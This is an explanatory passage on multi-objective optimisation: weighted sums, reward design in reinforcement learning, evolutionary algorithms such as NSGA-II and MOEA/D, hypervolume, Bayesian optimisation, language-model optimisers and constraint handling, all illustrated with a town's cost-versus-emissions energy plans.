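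Analysts often avoid this problem by rescaling each objective so that its best value on the front is 0 and its worst is 1. This removes the units, but the effect of the weights then depends on the range of plans available. Suppose the council gives cost a weight of 0.55 and emissions 0.45 after rescaling. A scores 0.45 and C scores 0.55, so A wins with the lower score. If the budget then rises to 15 million, D becomes feasible. Costs on the front now run from 6 to 15 and emissions from 2 to 10, so C's score falls to 0.42 while A's stays at 0.45. Adding D to the front therefore changes the winner from A to C, even though the weights are the same and D itself is not chosen.

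The weight on a rescaled objective is the value of moving from the worst to the best available level of that objective, compared with doing the same on the others. If all the options are about equally safe, safety can properly have a tiny weight, even for someone who cares about safety more than anything else. A statement like "emissions matter more than cost" is therefore too vague to set a weight, and analysts need to ask more careful questions to get one.

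Developers face the same issue when they train AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from numerical rewards by trial and error. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes training for agents that search for information before they answer a question. The reward is a score for the answer plus 0.25 times a score for progress in finding the right material. Because both scores run from 0 to 1, a completely wrong answer can never earn a higher reward than a perfect one. If the progress score ran from 0 to 100, the same weight of 0.25 would let it outweigh the answer score. The researchers also tried several values for this weight on 3,840 saved attempts to see how often the progress score would reverse the ranking of two attempts.

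Changing an objective's weight doesn't change the result in proportion. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) points out that doubling the reward for electricity doesn't necessarily double the electricity a system learns to produce. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Optimization* (Kong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same lack of proportion in language models trained for several qualities at once.

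### When results depend on chance

Reinforcement learning produces a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, like the release rules for the Red River reservoirs. The same policy can turn out well in one year and badly in the next. The standard version gives the software one reward at each step and looks for the policy with the highest average total. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the software gets a separate reward for each objective at each step, and someone has to decide whether to score the results before or after averaging them.

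Suppose two districts share a heating system that is short of fuel, and a policy gives them $x$ and $y$ hours of heating a day. The council cares about the worse-off district, so its score is $\min(x, y)$, and higher is better. One policy tosses a coin and gives one district 10 hours and the other none. Another always gives both districts 4 hours. For the coin toss, the two orders of calculation give

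$$\min\!\left(\tfrac{10+0}{2}, \tfrac{0+10}{2}\right) = 5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\min(10, 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\min(0, 10) = 0$$

The certain policy scores 4 either way. Averaging first therefore favours the coin toss, and scoring first favours the certain 4 hours.

The right order depends on whether people experience the average of many outcomes or just one outcome. If the system tosses the coin every hour, both districts get roughly their average each day, but if it tosses once for the whole winter, one district freezes. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter, who may want to balance time against cost over many months or on every trip, and who needs a different method for each. With a weighted sum the order makes no difference, which is one reason weighted sums are convenient. For example, the sum $x + y$ gives 10 for the coin toss and 8 for the certain policy whichever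 step comes first.

Choosing between plans at random can also fill in the dent in a front. A coin toss between plans A and C has an average cost of 9 million and average emissions of 6.5 kilotonnes. Both are lower than B's, so the coin toss dominates B if plans are judged only by averages. That comparison may be sensible for an operator who can alternate between two policies for years, but the town builds only once and would get the cost and emissions of either A or C, not their average.

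Rules like $\min(x, y)$ are hard to use with most reinforcement learning methods, which add up rewards step by step. Suppose one district gets 10 hours on Monday and the other gets 10 on Tuesday. The two-day totals are (10, 10), which score 10, but each day scores 0, so the daily scores add up to 0. Software that receives only the daily scores therefore gets no reward for alternating.

Hayes and colleagues have other objections to combining all objectives into one additive reward. Engineers usually adjust such a reward until the behaviour looks acceptable, so they see only a few of the possible compromises and make trade-offs that someone else, such as a government, should decide. The resulting behaviour is also hard to explain. If a robot with a single reward were asked why it didn't swerve to avoid a vase, it could report only that swerving would have lowered its expected score by 3.451.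 With separate objectives, it could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by half a percentage point. The owner could then dispute that estimate or the priority given to the dog over the vase.

One example compares two studies of the same task, engaging a clutch quickly and smoothly. The earlier study used a single reward and got acceptable results. The later one tried several scoring formulas and found some better policies. This is good evidence for trying more than one formula, but it doesn't show that a single formula could never have produced the better policies.

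Keeping objectives separate also has drawbacks. The software can learn a policy for each possible balance of objectives, so that users can switch when their preferences change. Kong and colleagues consider this too resource-intensive for large language models. Training one model for one set of weights is simpler, but changing the weights means training again from the start. They favour training a few models and combining them, but concede that their own version still performs worse than the other two approaches.

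### The dispute over a single reward

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed that everything people mean by goals amounts to maximising the expected total of one number. This is the reward hypothesis. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, with Sutton among them, made a further claim, that maximising a reward in a rich environment could be enough to produce perception, language and the other abilities associated with intelligence. A squirrel that only minimises hunger still has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and plan for winter. Silver and colleagues treated problems with several objectives as special cases, on the grounds that "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives". (A scalar is a single number.)

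Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that weighted combinations miss solutions in the concave parts of a front and that no single number can represent a strict priority order. They also argued that a single reward is the special case, because a method that handles any number of rewards can handle one, but the reverse isn't true. An agent trained only on a combined reward also has no basis for adapting when the priorities change.

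The argument about dents works against weighted sums but not against all single scores, because the Chebyshev distance is also a single score and it selects B. The argument about priority orders holds when objectives can take any value in a range, but it is weaker for a short list of plans. In the town, any weight above 5/6 on cost ranks the four affordable plans exactly as "cost first" would. The objection about changing priorities seems stronger, because it doesn't depend on the shape of the front.

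Vamplew and colleagues also pointed out that animals have separate drives, such as hunger and thirst, and that the value of food relative to water changes with the animal's condition. This weakens the case for a single reward less than they suggest, because the formula for a single reward can include how hungry the animal is. Their stronger argument was that people may be unable to design a single reward that produces the right behaviour, even if one exists.

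Much of the later work on this question concerns Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's latest step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proved that no such reward can express some tasks. In one example, an agent chooses between the same two actions in each of two places, and its task is to choose a different action in each place. Either arrangement is acceptable, but any Markov reward that makes both equally good also makes it equally good to choose the same action in both places.

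Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when a Markov reward exists. They describe a goal as a ranking of possible histories, including gambles between them, and prove that a Markov reward can represent the goal if and only if the ranking meets five conditions:

- Completeness: it ranks every pair, with ties allowed.
- Transitivity: it never goes round in a circle.
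- Independence: mixing two options with the same chance of a third does not change which is better.
- Continuity: for any option ranked between two others, some gamble on those two is exactly as good.
- Temporal indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step.

The heating example breaks a different condition depending on the order of calculation. When the council averages first, (10, 0) and (0, 10) both score 0, so it is indifferent between them. Independence then requires it to be indifferent between a coin toss over the two and a certain (0, 10), but the toss scores 5 and the certain outcome scores 0. Anyone who thinks a coin toss is a fair way to allocate something that can't be shared has a reason to reject independence. Bowling and colleagues show that maximising one reward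 while keeping the average of another above a limit can also violate independence.

When the council scores first, independence holds but temporal indifference fails. Ten hours for the second district are worth 10 if the first district has already had its 10 hours, and nothing if it hasn't. A single reward can still represent this goal if it depends on what has happened so far. A running total for each district would be enough here, but in general the reward may need a complete record of the past. Much of the disagreement between Silver and Vamplew is therefore about whether a single reward may depend on the past, and whether a reasonable goal must satisfy independence.

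Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, found that Markovian rewards cannot express most multi-objective tasks or most tasks that involve attitudes to risk. "Most" here refers to all mathematically possible tasks of these kinds, and the proportion could be different among the tasks people actually want done.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) questions completeness, the assumption that any two options can be ranked. It argues that writing a goal as a reward function rules out options that cannot be compared and values that have no common measure. Being indifferent between two options is different from having no view about them. A council that is indifferent between A and C can toss a coin, but one that has not yet decided what a kilotonne is worth has no ranking for a reward to represent. An engineer who writes the reward anyway has to make up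 that value.

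## Searching for the whole set of best trade-offs

A scalarisation returns one plan at a time, and the analyst has to fix the weights or caps before the council has seen how they affect each goal. The alternative is to search for the whole Pareto front and let the council choose from it afterwards. Evolutionary algorithms suit this task because they work with a population of plans, which can spread out along the front. These algorithms create new plans in much the same way as one another and differ mainly in which plans they keep.

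### One generation of NSGA-II

One of the most widely used is NSGA-II, short for "non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm", which comes from Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002), in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*. It repeats a cycle, or generation, until the results stop improving or the computing budget runs out. Suppose an analyst runs it for the town with a population of four plans: A, B, C and E. (Real runs often use hundreds.)

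The software starts by creating new plans. For each one, it draws two existing plans at random and makes the better-ranked one a parent, then finds another parent in the same way. It mixes the parents' decision variables and adds a small random change. A child of A and C might have A's solar panels, C's heat pumps and slightly more wind power than either. The engineers' formulas then give the child's cost and emissions. Doing this four times produces four new plans, P, Q, R and S, all within the budget.

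Next, the software pools parents and children so that a worse child doesn't replace a good parent. It then sorts the pool into layers by dominance. Layer 1 contains every plan that no other plan in the pool dominates. The software sets layer 1 aside and repeats the test on the remaining plans to find layer 2, and so on.

| Plan | Cost (millions) | Emissions (kilotonnes a year) | Layer | Crowding distance |
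|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 10 | 1 | infinite |
| P | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3.5 |
| B | 10 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Q | 11 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 12 | 3 | 1 | infinite |
| E | 11 | 8 | 2 | |
| R | 13 | 5 | 2 | |
| S | 12 | 9 | 3 | |

Only four plans can survive, and layer 1 has five. The software separates them by crowding distance, which measures how much empty space surrounds a plan on the front. For each objective $i$, it takes the values of the nearest plans above and below, $u_i$ and $l_i$, and averages the gaps over all $m$ objectives:

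$$c(x) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} (u_i - l_i)$$

P's neighbours, A and B, are 4 million apart in cost and 3 kilotonnes apart in emissions, so P scores 3.5. A and C have a neighbour on only one side, which makes their distance infinite and protects the ends of the front. Q has the least space and drops out, and the next generation starts from A, P, B and C. If layer 1 had contained only three plans, the last place would have gone to a plan from layer 2. (Adding millions to kilotonnes causes the same trouble with units as a weighted sum does, so software usually rescales the objectives first. Here that gives the same result.)

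In the earlier methods that Deb and colleagues set out to improve, the work of sorting grew with the cube of the population size. In NSGA-II it grows with the square, so sorting a population of 100 takes roughly a hundredth of the work.

Q drops out even though no plan in the pool dominates it, and it may well be on the true front. An analyst can prevent such losses by having the software keep an archive of every undominated plan it finds. But the software compares plans only with others it has tested, so a plan it never tried could dominate half the archive. The search also relies on chance, so a second run can return a different front.

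### MOEA/D and NSGA-III

Zhang and Li (2007) introduced MOEA/D, which divides the problem into many single-objective ones and solves them together. Each place in the population has its own set of weights and holds the best plan found so far for those weights. The sets are spread evenly from "only cost counts" to "only emissions count". The software usually scores plans by weighted Chebyshev distance, which lets it find plans in dents in the trade-off curve. To create a new plan for a place, it combines plans from places with similar weights, since a good plan for one set of weights is often nearly right for a similar set.

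With four places, the weights on cost would be 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The best plans in the pool for these weights are A, P, Q and C, so MOEA/D drops B and keeps Q. B would be the best plan at equal weights, but none of the four places uses them. Evenly spread weights can therefore miss good plans, although a larger population leaves smaller gaps. Zhang and Li used a more advanced way of dividing the problem and obtained very evenly spread solutions on test problems with three objectives.

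Kalyanmoy Deb and Himanshu Jain published NSGA-III in 2014 for problems with many objectives. It sorts plans into layers like NSGA-II, but uses preset directions instead of crowding distance, as Schwanke, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multi-Objective Hierarchical Optimization with Large Language Models*. After rescaling the objectives, the software assigns each plan to the nearest direction and fills places first from the directions with the fewest plans. With four evenly spaced directions, A and P share one, B and Q share another, C has its own, and the fourth is empty. A, Q and C survive because each is the closest plan to its direction, and the software picks P or B at random for the last place.

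### Measuring a front by its hypervolume

Comparing these methods requires a way to score a whole set of plans. The usual measure is hypervolume, the size of the region that the set dominates, up to a reference point worse than all the plans in it. For a set $S$ of objective values and a reference point $r$:

$$HV(S) = \text{volume of } \{\, z : a \le z \le r \text{ for at least one } a \in S \,\}$$

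With two objectives, this is an area. For the town, we can use the reference point (14, 11), where 14 is the budget limit and 11 is an emissions level slightly worse than A's. The area divides into three strips.

| Cost range | Width | Lowest emissions at that cost | Height up to 11 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 10 | 4 | 10 (A) | 1 | 4 |
| 10 to 12 | 2 | 7 (B) | 4 | 8 |
| 12 to 14 | 2 | 3 (C) | 8 | 16 |

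A, B and C together cover an area of 28. Without B, the middle strip would have a height of only 1 and the total would fall to 22, so B alone accounts for 6. E adds nothing, because B already dominates everything that E dominates. Hypervolume measures B's contribution, which no weighted sum could do. Reporting emissions in tonnes would multiply every area by 1,000 without changing which set scores higher.

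However, a set of plans can have a larger hypervolume than another without being clearly better. A clearly better set contains, for every plan in the other set, a plan that is at least as good on all objectives, and it always has a larger hypervolume. B and C together cover 24, while A and C cover 22, but a council with only 6 million to spend needs the set with A. Emmerich and Deutz cite a proof that no measure that gives each set a single number can avoid this kind of problem.

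Comparing two sets directly can show whether one is better. The epsilon indicator is the amount by which every value in one set would have to improve for that set to match or beat every plan in the other. The set of A and C would need an improvement of 2 to match or beat B, because C would then cost 10 million. The set of B and C would need an improvement of 4 to match or beat A. Since both numbers are above zero, neither set is clearly better.

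Some algorithms also use hypervolume to choose which plans to keep. SMS-EMOA creates one new plan at a time and discards the one that contributes least. As long as the reference point stays fixed, the population's hypervolume can never fall, which NSGA-II does not guarantee. But in layer 1, A contributes 1, B and Q contribute 2 each, P contributes 3 and C contributes 4, so the software would discard A, the cheapest plan in the town. If the reference point were at 20 kilotonnes instead of 11, A would contribute 10 and the software would keep it. An analyst who wants to keep the ends of the front has to set the reference point well beyond them.

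Between them, the four methods could discard every plan in layer 1 except C. The effect is much smaller with hundreds of places, because a discarded plan usually has a close substitute.

A recent comparison suggests that the choice between NSGA-II and MOEA/D matters little on easy problems. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Amortized Pareto-Front Generators for Constrained Bi-Objective Convex Optimization*, ran both on five families of two-objective problems, with 300 plans and 500 generations. They scored each result by dividing its hypervolume by that of a reference front. MOEA/D did better in every family, but only by 0.002 or 0.003, with scores from 0.977 to 0.989. It took an average of 25 seconds per problem, compared with 32 for NSGA-II.

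Weighted sums with an exact solver beat both, scoring 0.985 to 0.990 in about 5 seconds. This was expected because the problems were convex, so their fronts had no dents. Evolutionary search is more useful where exact solvers aren't suitable, as with the Red River reservoirs, whose objectives came from simulations.

### Why many objectives make the search harder

Sorting by dominance works only if some plans dominate others, and this becomes rare as objectives multiply. Suppose two plans have random values on $m$ objectives, with no ties and no link between the objectives. Either plan has a chance of $(1/2)^m$ of being better on all of them, so the chance that one dominates the other is

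$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^m = 2^{1-m}$$

This is 1/2 for two objectives, 1/16 for five and 1/512 for ten.

Adding objectives makes NSGA-II rely much more on crowding distance. Suppose 200 random plans compete for 100 places. With two objectives, layer 1 contains about six plans on average, so dominance determines most of the selection. With ten objectives, layer 1 contains more than 160, so dominance rules out fewer than 40 plans and NSGA-II has to eliminate at least 60 more by crowding distance. Crowding distance favours isolated plans, but a plan may be isolated because it is terrible on one objective.

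Real objectives are rarely independent. If two of them always rise and fall together, they count as one, and Emmerich and Deutz suggest merging them. If they conflict, dominance is even rarer than the formula implies. Dominance also becomes rarer as the search succeeds, because the surviving plans are all close to the front.

Hypervolume still separates plans when dominance can't, but it becomes expensive to calculate. With two or three objectives the calculation is fast. Beyond that, unless a famous conjecture in computer science (that P does not equal NP) is false, the time grows faster than any fixed power of the number of objectives. One algorithm, HypE, estimates the volume by random sampling instead. Emmerich and Deutz note that analysts typically prefer methods like MOEA/D here, because each set of weights ranks all the plans however many objectives there are. They also recommend asking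 the decision maker for preferences during the search, which gives a stricter ranking than dominance. (Drawing the front becomes a problem too, and people struggle to choose from a large one.)

All this gives analysts a technical reason to leave goals out of a model. If the town added eight goals to cost and emissions, including noise, jobs and the look of the riverside, it would have ten objectives. An analyst might drop or merge some just to make the search work.

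### Bayesian optimisation for costly tests

The evolutionary runs by Xu and colleagues used 300 plans and 500 generations, so they evaluated about 150,000 plans per problem. That is practical if a formula can evaluate each plan in a fraction of a millisecond, but if the town's engineers needed a day-long simulation for each plan, it would take over 400 years. Bayesian optimisation is for cases like this, where an analyst can run only a few dozen tests and has to choose each one carefully.

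The software begins with a handful of tested plans and fits a surrogate to them. The surrogate, often a statistical model known as a Gaussian process, predicts each objective for an untested plan and estimates how far off the prediction might be. Predictions are usually more certain close to tested plans. From these, the software calculates how much hypervolume each candidate would add on average:

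$$\text{EHVI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, HV(S \cup \{f(x)\}) - HV(S) \,\big]$$

Here $S$ contains the objective values of the tested plans, $f(x)$ is the candidate's unknown objective values, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those possible values. The full expression is the expected hypervolume improvement. The engineers test the candidate with the highest expected improvement, the software refits the surrogate to include the result, and the cycle repeats until the testing budget runs out.

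Suppose the town has tested A, B and C, which together have a hypervolume of 28, and has two candidates left that both cost 9 million. The surrogate predicts with certainty that the safe candidate emits 7 kilotonnes, which would raise the hypervolume by 3. The uncertain candidate has an even chance of emitting 5 or 9 kilotonnes. At 5 it would add 9, and at 9 it would add 1, so its expected gain is 5. The software therefore recommends testing the uncertain candidate, even though both candidates have the same expected emissions. A bad result would use up a test but leave the town with the plans it already has, while a good result would improve the front a great deal.

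Schwanke and colleagues call this measure the standard choice. Newer versions avoid rounding tiny expected gains down to zero. They also pick several candidates at once so that engineers can test them in parallel.

The front that Bayesian optimisation returns normally consists of tested plans, so errors in the surrogate can waste tests but don't give the council false figures. As with evolutionary search, there may be a better plan that nobody tested.

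### Language models that suggest plans to test

Standard methods have no direct way to use knowledge expressed in words, such as the fact that thinner steel makes a car lighter but less safe. In January 2026, Schwanke and colleagues published MOHOLLM, which puts a language model inside a structured search to use what the model has learned about such things.

In each round, the software divides the space of possible plans into boxes and scores them. A box scores highly if its tested plans contribute a lot of hypervolume, if those contributions vary widely, or if the box is large. The software then picks five boxes at random, favouring high scores. For each of these boxes, the language model receives the results so far and the box's boundaries, and proposes five plans inside it. It also predicts the objective values of all 25 proposals. The software tests the four that would give the largest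 hypervolume if the predictions were right.

The researchers tried this on 15 problems with up to four objectives. Twelve were artificial, and three came from engineering: penicillin production, car design for frontal crashes, and car design for side crashes. They ran each method ten times, with 50 tests per run. The baselines were two Bayesian methods, 11 evolutionary algorithms and a version in which the language model searched the whole space without boxes. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the main language model.

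The boxes helped on most problems. Without them, the language model tended to get stuck in one area on the engineering problems. On the artificial problems, MOHOLLM performed within the range of the evolutionary algorithms and did not surpass the Bayesian methods. On the engineering problems, it beat every evolutionary algorithm but remained behind the Bayesian methods. These results are weaker than the abstract's claim that MOHOLLM is on par with standard evolutionary and Bayesian methods.

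Its win over evolutionary search is weak evidence in its favour, because 50 tests are far too few for that kind of method. A population of 300, like the one Xu and colleagues used, would not have completed its first generation. With so few tests, the relevant comparison is with the Bayesian methods, which beat it.

The language model did contribute something, since its proposals beat random ones from the same boxes. Describing the problem in the prompt usually helped too. This could be because the model's training data covered some general engineering, or because it included the benchmarks' published formulas, and the experiments don't show which. On the side-crash problem, the language model's predictions also ranked plans much more accurately than a Gaussian process did. But the Gaussian process did so badly there that it may have been set up badly, especially as the Bayesian methods did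 well on the same problem.

Language models also had trouble keeping their proposals inside the boxes. On the frontal-crash problem, the software rejected 6% of the proposals from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 52% of those from Llama 3.1 8B, mostly for this reason. A run cost 3 to 67 US cents, depending on the model, and took 5 to 50 minutes. Both are negligible if each test takes a day, but the cost rises with the number of variables, which makes long searches impractical.

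Schwanke and colleagues prove that, with unlimited tests, MOHOLLM will get as close as anyone likes to every Pareto optimal plan. This guarantees nothing about a front after 50 tests. The theorem lists four assumptions, but the proof also needs a fifth, that the language model has some chance of proposing a plan in every part of a box. Picking points at random would also satisfy that assumption, so the proof doesn't show that the language model's judgement helps.

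### Language models that write out the front

Xu and colleagues removed the search. Their system, DIPS, published in May 2026, is a language model that takes a problem's formulas and outputs 20 plans along its front. They call this approach amortised because the heavy computation happens once, in training, and each new problem is then quick to solve.

The researchers generated 50,000 training problems for each size from 10 to 20 variables, in each of five families. Exact solvers found the front of each problem with the epsilon-constraint method, and the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, to reproduce these fronts. Training failed completely when the model had to write ordinary decimals. The researchers then represented every number with two new symbols, one for the sign, whole part and first decimal place, and another for the next three places. This helped, but about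 half or more of the plans were still infeasible in three families, and all were infeasible in the other two. Results improved in the three easier families when the new symbols started from what the model had already learned about digits. A standard language-model score counts 4.9 and 900 as equally wrong if the answer is 5, so later stages of training penalised answers by their distance from the right number. The model did well in every family only with all three changes.

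The comparison covered all five families. The hypervolume ratio is again the share of the reference front's hypervolume.

| Method | Feasible plans | Hypervolume ratio | Average time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 62–71% | 0.44–0.55 | 6.2 seconds |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 79–92% | 0.55–0.60 | 1.8 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V3, writing its own search code | 81–88% | 0.70–0.77 | 3.8 minutes |
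| DIPS, one attempt | 97–99% | 0.95–0.98 | 0.16 seconds |
| DIPS, four attempts merged | 100% | 0.96–1.00 | 0.49 seconds |

DIPS is clearly better than the general models at this task, but the table makes it look better than it is. The 100% in the last row is partly automatic, because the merging step discards infeasible plans before the count. GPT-5.2 also had to write its plans directly, whereas in practice it could call a solver.

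The prompts also contain much of the answer. Each includes two anchors, the best feasible plan for each objective, which a solver has to compute beforehand. When Xu and colleagues left the anchors out, training collapsed. In these problems, any blend of two feasible plans is feasible, and a blend halfway between the anchors does at least as well on each objective as the average of the anchors' scores. It follows from the definition of the hypervolume ratio that 20 evenly spaced blends of the anchors would score at least 0.56. GPT-5.2 Instant scored lower in every family, although its prompts had the same content, according to the paper's appendix.

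DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, did use blending. On one problem it wrote over 9,000 tokens (word fragments), many of them to check the anchors number by number. It listed the two anchors and three blends, then padded the list to 20 plans by making small random changes. Only six of the 20 were feasible.

Exact solvers are stronger competitors. Given the same half-second limit, methods that solve a series of single-objective problems had slightly larger hypervolumes than DIPS in four of the five families, though DIPS returned a slightly higher share of feasible plans. Xu and colleagues present DIPS as a single interface that spares users from setting up a method for each problem, and do not claim that it replaces solvers when time is unlimited.

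DIPS also works only on problems like those in its training. It handles two objectives, and both the objectives and the feasible set must be convex, so it can't handle the town's problem, whose front has a dent. Its results worsen quickly on larger problems. With 21 variables, one more than in training, all its plans for the three easier families were still feasible, with ratios of 0.89 to 0.93. With 23 variables, 9% of its plans for the hardest family were feasible, and the ratio was 0.10.

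DIPS does not guarantee that any plan it writes is on the front. Mathematical analysis supports its way of writing numbers and its training method, but Xu and colleagues state that this analysis does not prove the model will generalise. A short program can instantly check whether a plan meets the constraints, but checking whether a better plan exists takes a solver, which could have found the front without DIPS.

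## How constraints are enforced and when they are broken

Plan D costs 15 million and the town can spend only 14 million, so the software has to exclude it. There are several ways to do this, some much more reliable than others.

| Mechanism | What happens to a plan that breaks a limit | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | It cannot be a solution | Every solution meets every limit in the model, within a tiny tolerance |
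| Penalty | Its score gets worse | None, unless the penalty is large enough |
| Feasible-first ranking | It ranks below every feasible plan | The search keeps a feasible plan if it finds one |
| Lagrange multiplier | Its score gets worse, at a price the software adjusts | A bound on how good a feasible plan can be |
| Written instruction | It depends on the language model | None |

### Exact solvers

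An exact solver accepts a plan as a solution only if it meets every constraint. Variables that must be whole numbers make such plans hard to find, and solvers usually handle them by branching. The solver first ignores the whole-number rule. If the cheapest plan then has 2.5 wind turbines, the solver creates two new problems, one with at most two turbines and one with at least three, and solves each. It abandons a branch if no plan in it is feasible, or if the branch's cheapest plan, with fractions allowed, costs more than a whole-number plan already found. When no branches remain, the cheapest whole-number plan found is the cheapest that meets every constraint.

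Because computers round numbers, solvers typically accept a plan that exceeds a limit by about a millionth. Xu and colleagues allowed 0.00005 because their language model wrote numbers to four decimal places. The guarantee that a plan is feasible also depends on the solver having enough time. In Xu and colleagues' half-second runs, several classical methods produced infeasible plans between 1% and 4% of the time.

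### Penalties

A penalty lets the software consider infeasible plans but makes them look worse. If $f(x)$ is a plan's score, $g(x)$ is the amount by which it exceeds the limit, and $p$ is the penalty per unit, the software minimises

$$f(x) + p \cdot \max(0,\, g(x))$$

Suppose the council scores plans by cost plus four times emissions, and the lowest score wins. D scores 23, C scores 24, and the other plans score much higher, so D wins if nothing enforces the budget. D is 1 million over budget. A penalty of 0.5 per million over raises its score to 23.5, so it still wins, but a penalty of 2 per million raises it to 25, so C wins.

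The penalty has to be above 1 because breaking the budget by a million improves the score by 1. That threshold depends on the other figures in the model. If the engineers found that D emits only 1 kilotonne, its score would fall to 19, and only a penalty above 5 would rule it out. A penalty that worked last year can fail after a routine update. An analyst could set it at a million to be safe, but very large penalties cause rounding errors and can stop a search that improves plans in small steps from reaching better ones.

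Many programs square the excess, which makes the formula smoother but allows small breaches. Suppose the town could overspend by any amount, $v$ million, and each extra million improved the score by 1. The software would minimise $-v + pv^2$, which is lowest at $v = 1/(2p)$. With $p = 2$ the town overspends by 250,000, and with $p = 50$ by 10,000. No value of $p$ brings the overspend to zero. A small breach may be acceptable for a budget, but not for the critical temperature of a chemical reactor, one of the limits Emmerich and Deutz use to illustrate constraints.

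### Ranking feasible plans first

Evolutionary algorithms can enforce constraints without a penalty by changing how they compare two plans. In NSGA-II, for example, a feasible plan beats an infeasible one, whatever their objective values. If both plans are infeasible, the one that breaks the limits by less wins. If both are feasible, the algorithm compares them by dominance as usual.

Under this rule even E, which B dominates, beats D. Once the population contains a feasible plan, no infeasible plan can replace it. But the rule doesn't guarantee that the search will find a feasible plan. If it finds none, the software returns the least infeasible plan it evaluated. The rule can also slow the search down. A plan that costs 14.1 million and emits nothing might need only one small change to become the best plan in the town, but it ranks below every feasible plan, so the search may discard it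 before making that change.

### Lagrange multipliers

A Lagrange multiplier, written $\lambda$, is also a price on exceeding a limit. It differs from a penalty in that a plan earns credit for staying under the limit, and the software adjusts the price as it goes. It minimises

$$L(x, \lambda) = f(x) + \lambda\, g(x), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

With the same scores as before, C gets $24 - 2\lambda$ because it leaves 2 million unspent, and D gets $23 + \lambda$. D wins if $\lambda$ is below 1/3. Above that C wins, until $\lambda$ passes 3.67 and the credit for unspent money is large enough for A to win. Setting $\lambda$ too high therefore leads to a worse plan. A simple penalty doesn't have this problem on a short list like this one.

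To find $\lambda$, the software raises it when the winning plan is over budget and lowers it when the plan is under. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0 and changes by 0.2 for every million over or under budget. D wins at 0, so $\lambda$ rises to 0.2. D wins again, and $\lambda$ rises to 0.4. C then wins at 2 million under budget, which brings $\lambda$ back to 0, and the cycle D, D, C repeats forever. The average cost is (15 + 15 + 12)/3, or exactly the 14 million budget, although two of every three plans exceed it. Smaller steps would not help, because $\lambda$ would still fall for as long as C wins.

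In convex problems, under mild conditions, some multiplier gives the best feasible plan the lowest value of $L$. Without convexity there may be no such multiplier, but the lowest $L$ at any nonnegative multiplier is still a lower bound on the scores of all feasible plans. This is because a feasible plan never has a positive $g(x)$, so its $L$ is never above its true score. At $\lambda = 1/3$ the bound is 23.33, so C, which scores 24, is within 0.67 of the best possible score.

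### What a limit costs

The shadow price of a limit is the amount by which the best result would change if the limit moved by one unit. When the town minimises cost under a cap on emissions, a cap of 7 kilotonnes gives B and a cap of 3 gives C. Tightening the cap from 7 to 3 therefore costs

$$\frac{12 - 10}{7 - 3} = 0.5 \text{ million per kilotonne}$$

In a smooth problem, the shadow price is the slope at a single point and equals the Lagrange multiplier at the best plan. In the town's problem it is only an average, because the town must spend the whole 2 million as soon as the cap drops below 7. It also varies along the front: lowering the cap from 10 to 7 costs 1.33 million per kilotonne, while lowering it from 3 to 2 would cost 3 million if the budget allowed it.

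The council can use shadow prices to see which limits are worth arguing about. If it would pay a million to avoid a kilotonne, a cap of 7 is too loose. The budget has a shadow price of zero in this version of the problem because the cheapest plan costs less than 14 million under either cap, so a bigger budget would change nothing. Deleting the budget from the model would still be risky, because the limit could start to matter as soon as prices rise.

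The penalty threshold was also a shadow price. When the council scored plans by cost plus four times emissions, raising the budget from 14 to 15 million would have improved the best score from 24 to 23. A penalty therefore works only if it adds more than 1 point to the score for each million over budget.

### When the limits clash

Suppose the council wants emissions of at most 2 kilotonnes and a cost of at most 14 million. Only D meets the emissions limit, but it costs too much, so the feasible set is empty. An exact solver reports that the problem is infeasible. In a model with thousands of constraints, that result is little help by itself, so many solvers can also search for a small set of constraints that cannot all be met together.

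One method removes the limits one at a time. If a grant also requires the town to spend at least 5 million, the solver first removes the grant rule. The problem is still infeasible, so that rule isn't needed to explain the clash and stays out. The solver then removes the emissions cap. Plans A, B, C and E become feasible, so the cap is part of the clash and goes back in. Removing the budget makes D feasible, so the budget goes back in as well. That leaves the cap and the budget, which can't both be met, although either can be met alone.

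A set like this, in which every limit is needed for the clash, is called an irreducible infeasible subset. If a model contains several such sets, the order in which the solver removes limits determines which one it finds. Finding the smallest can take far longer.

The software can then work out the repairs. Raising the budget by 1 million would allow D, and raising the cap by 1 kilotonne would allow C. The council should choose between these repairs, because they are measured in different units and affect different people.

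Penalties can hide the fact that no plan meets both the budget and the emissions cap. With a penalty of 2 for each million over budget and 2 for each kilotonne over the cap, D scores 25 and C scores 26, so the software returns D. Unless someone checks D's cost, nobody learns that the council's limits can't both be met. Feasible-first ranking has a similar problem. D is 1 million over budget and C is 1 kilotonne over the cap, so which plan is "least infeasible" depends on how the analyst converts one unit into the other.

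### Why the best plan is often on the limit

Optimisation pushes plans towards limits. If cutting emissions costs money, the cheapest plan under a cap will emit as much as the cap allows, or as close to that as any available plan can. In linear programming, if a best plan exists and the feasible set has corners, at least one best plan is at a corner. With 20 variables, at least 20 limits hold exactly at each corner, though many may be trivial, such as not buying a negative number of solar panels.

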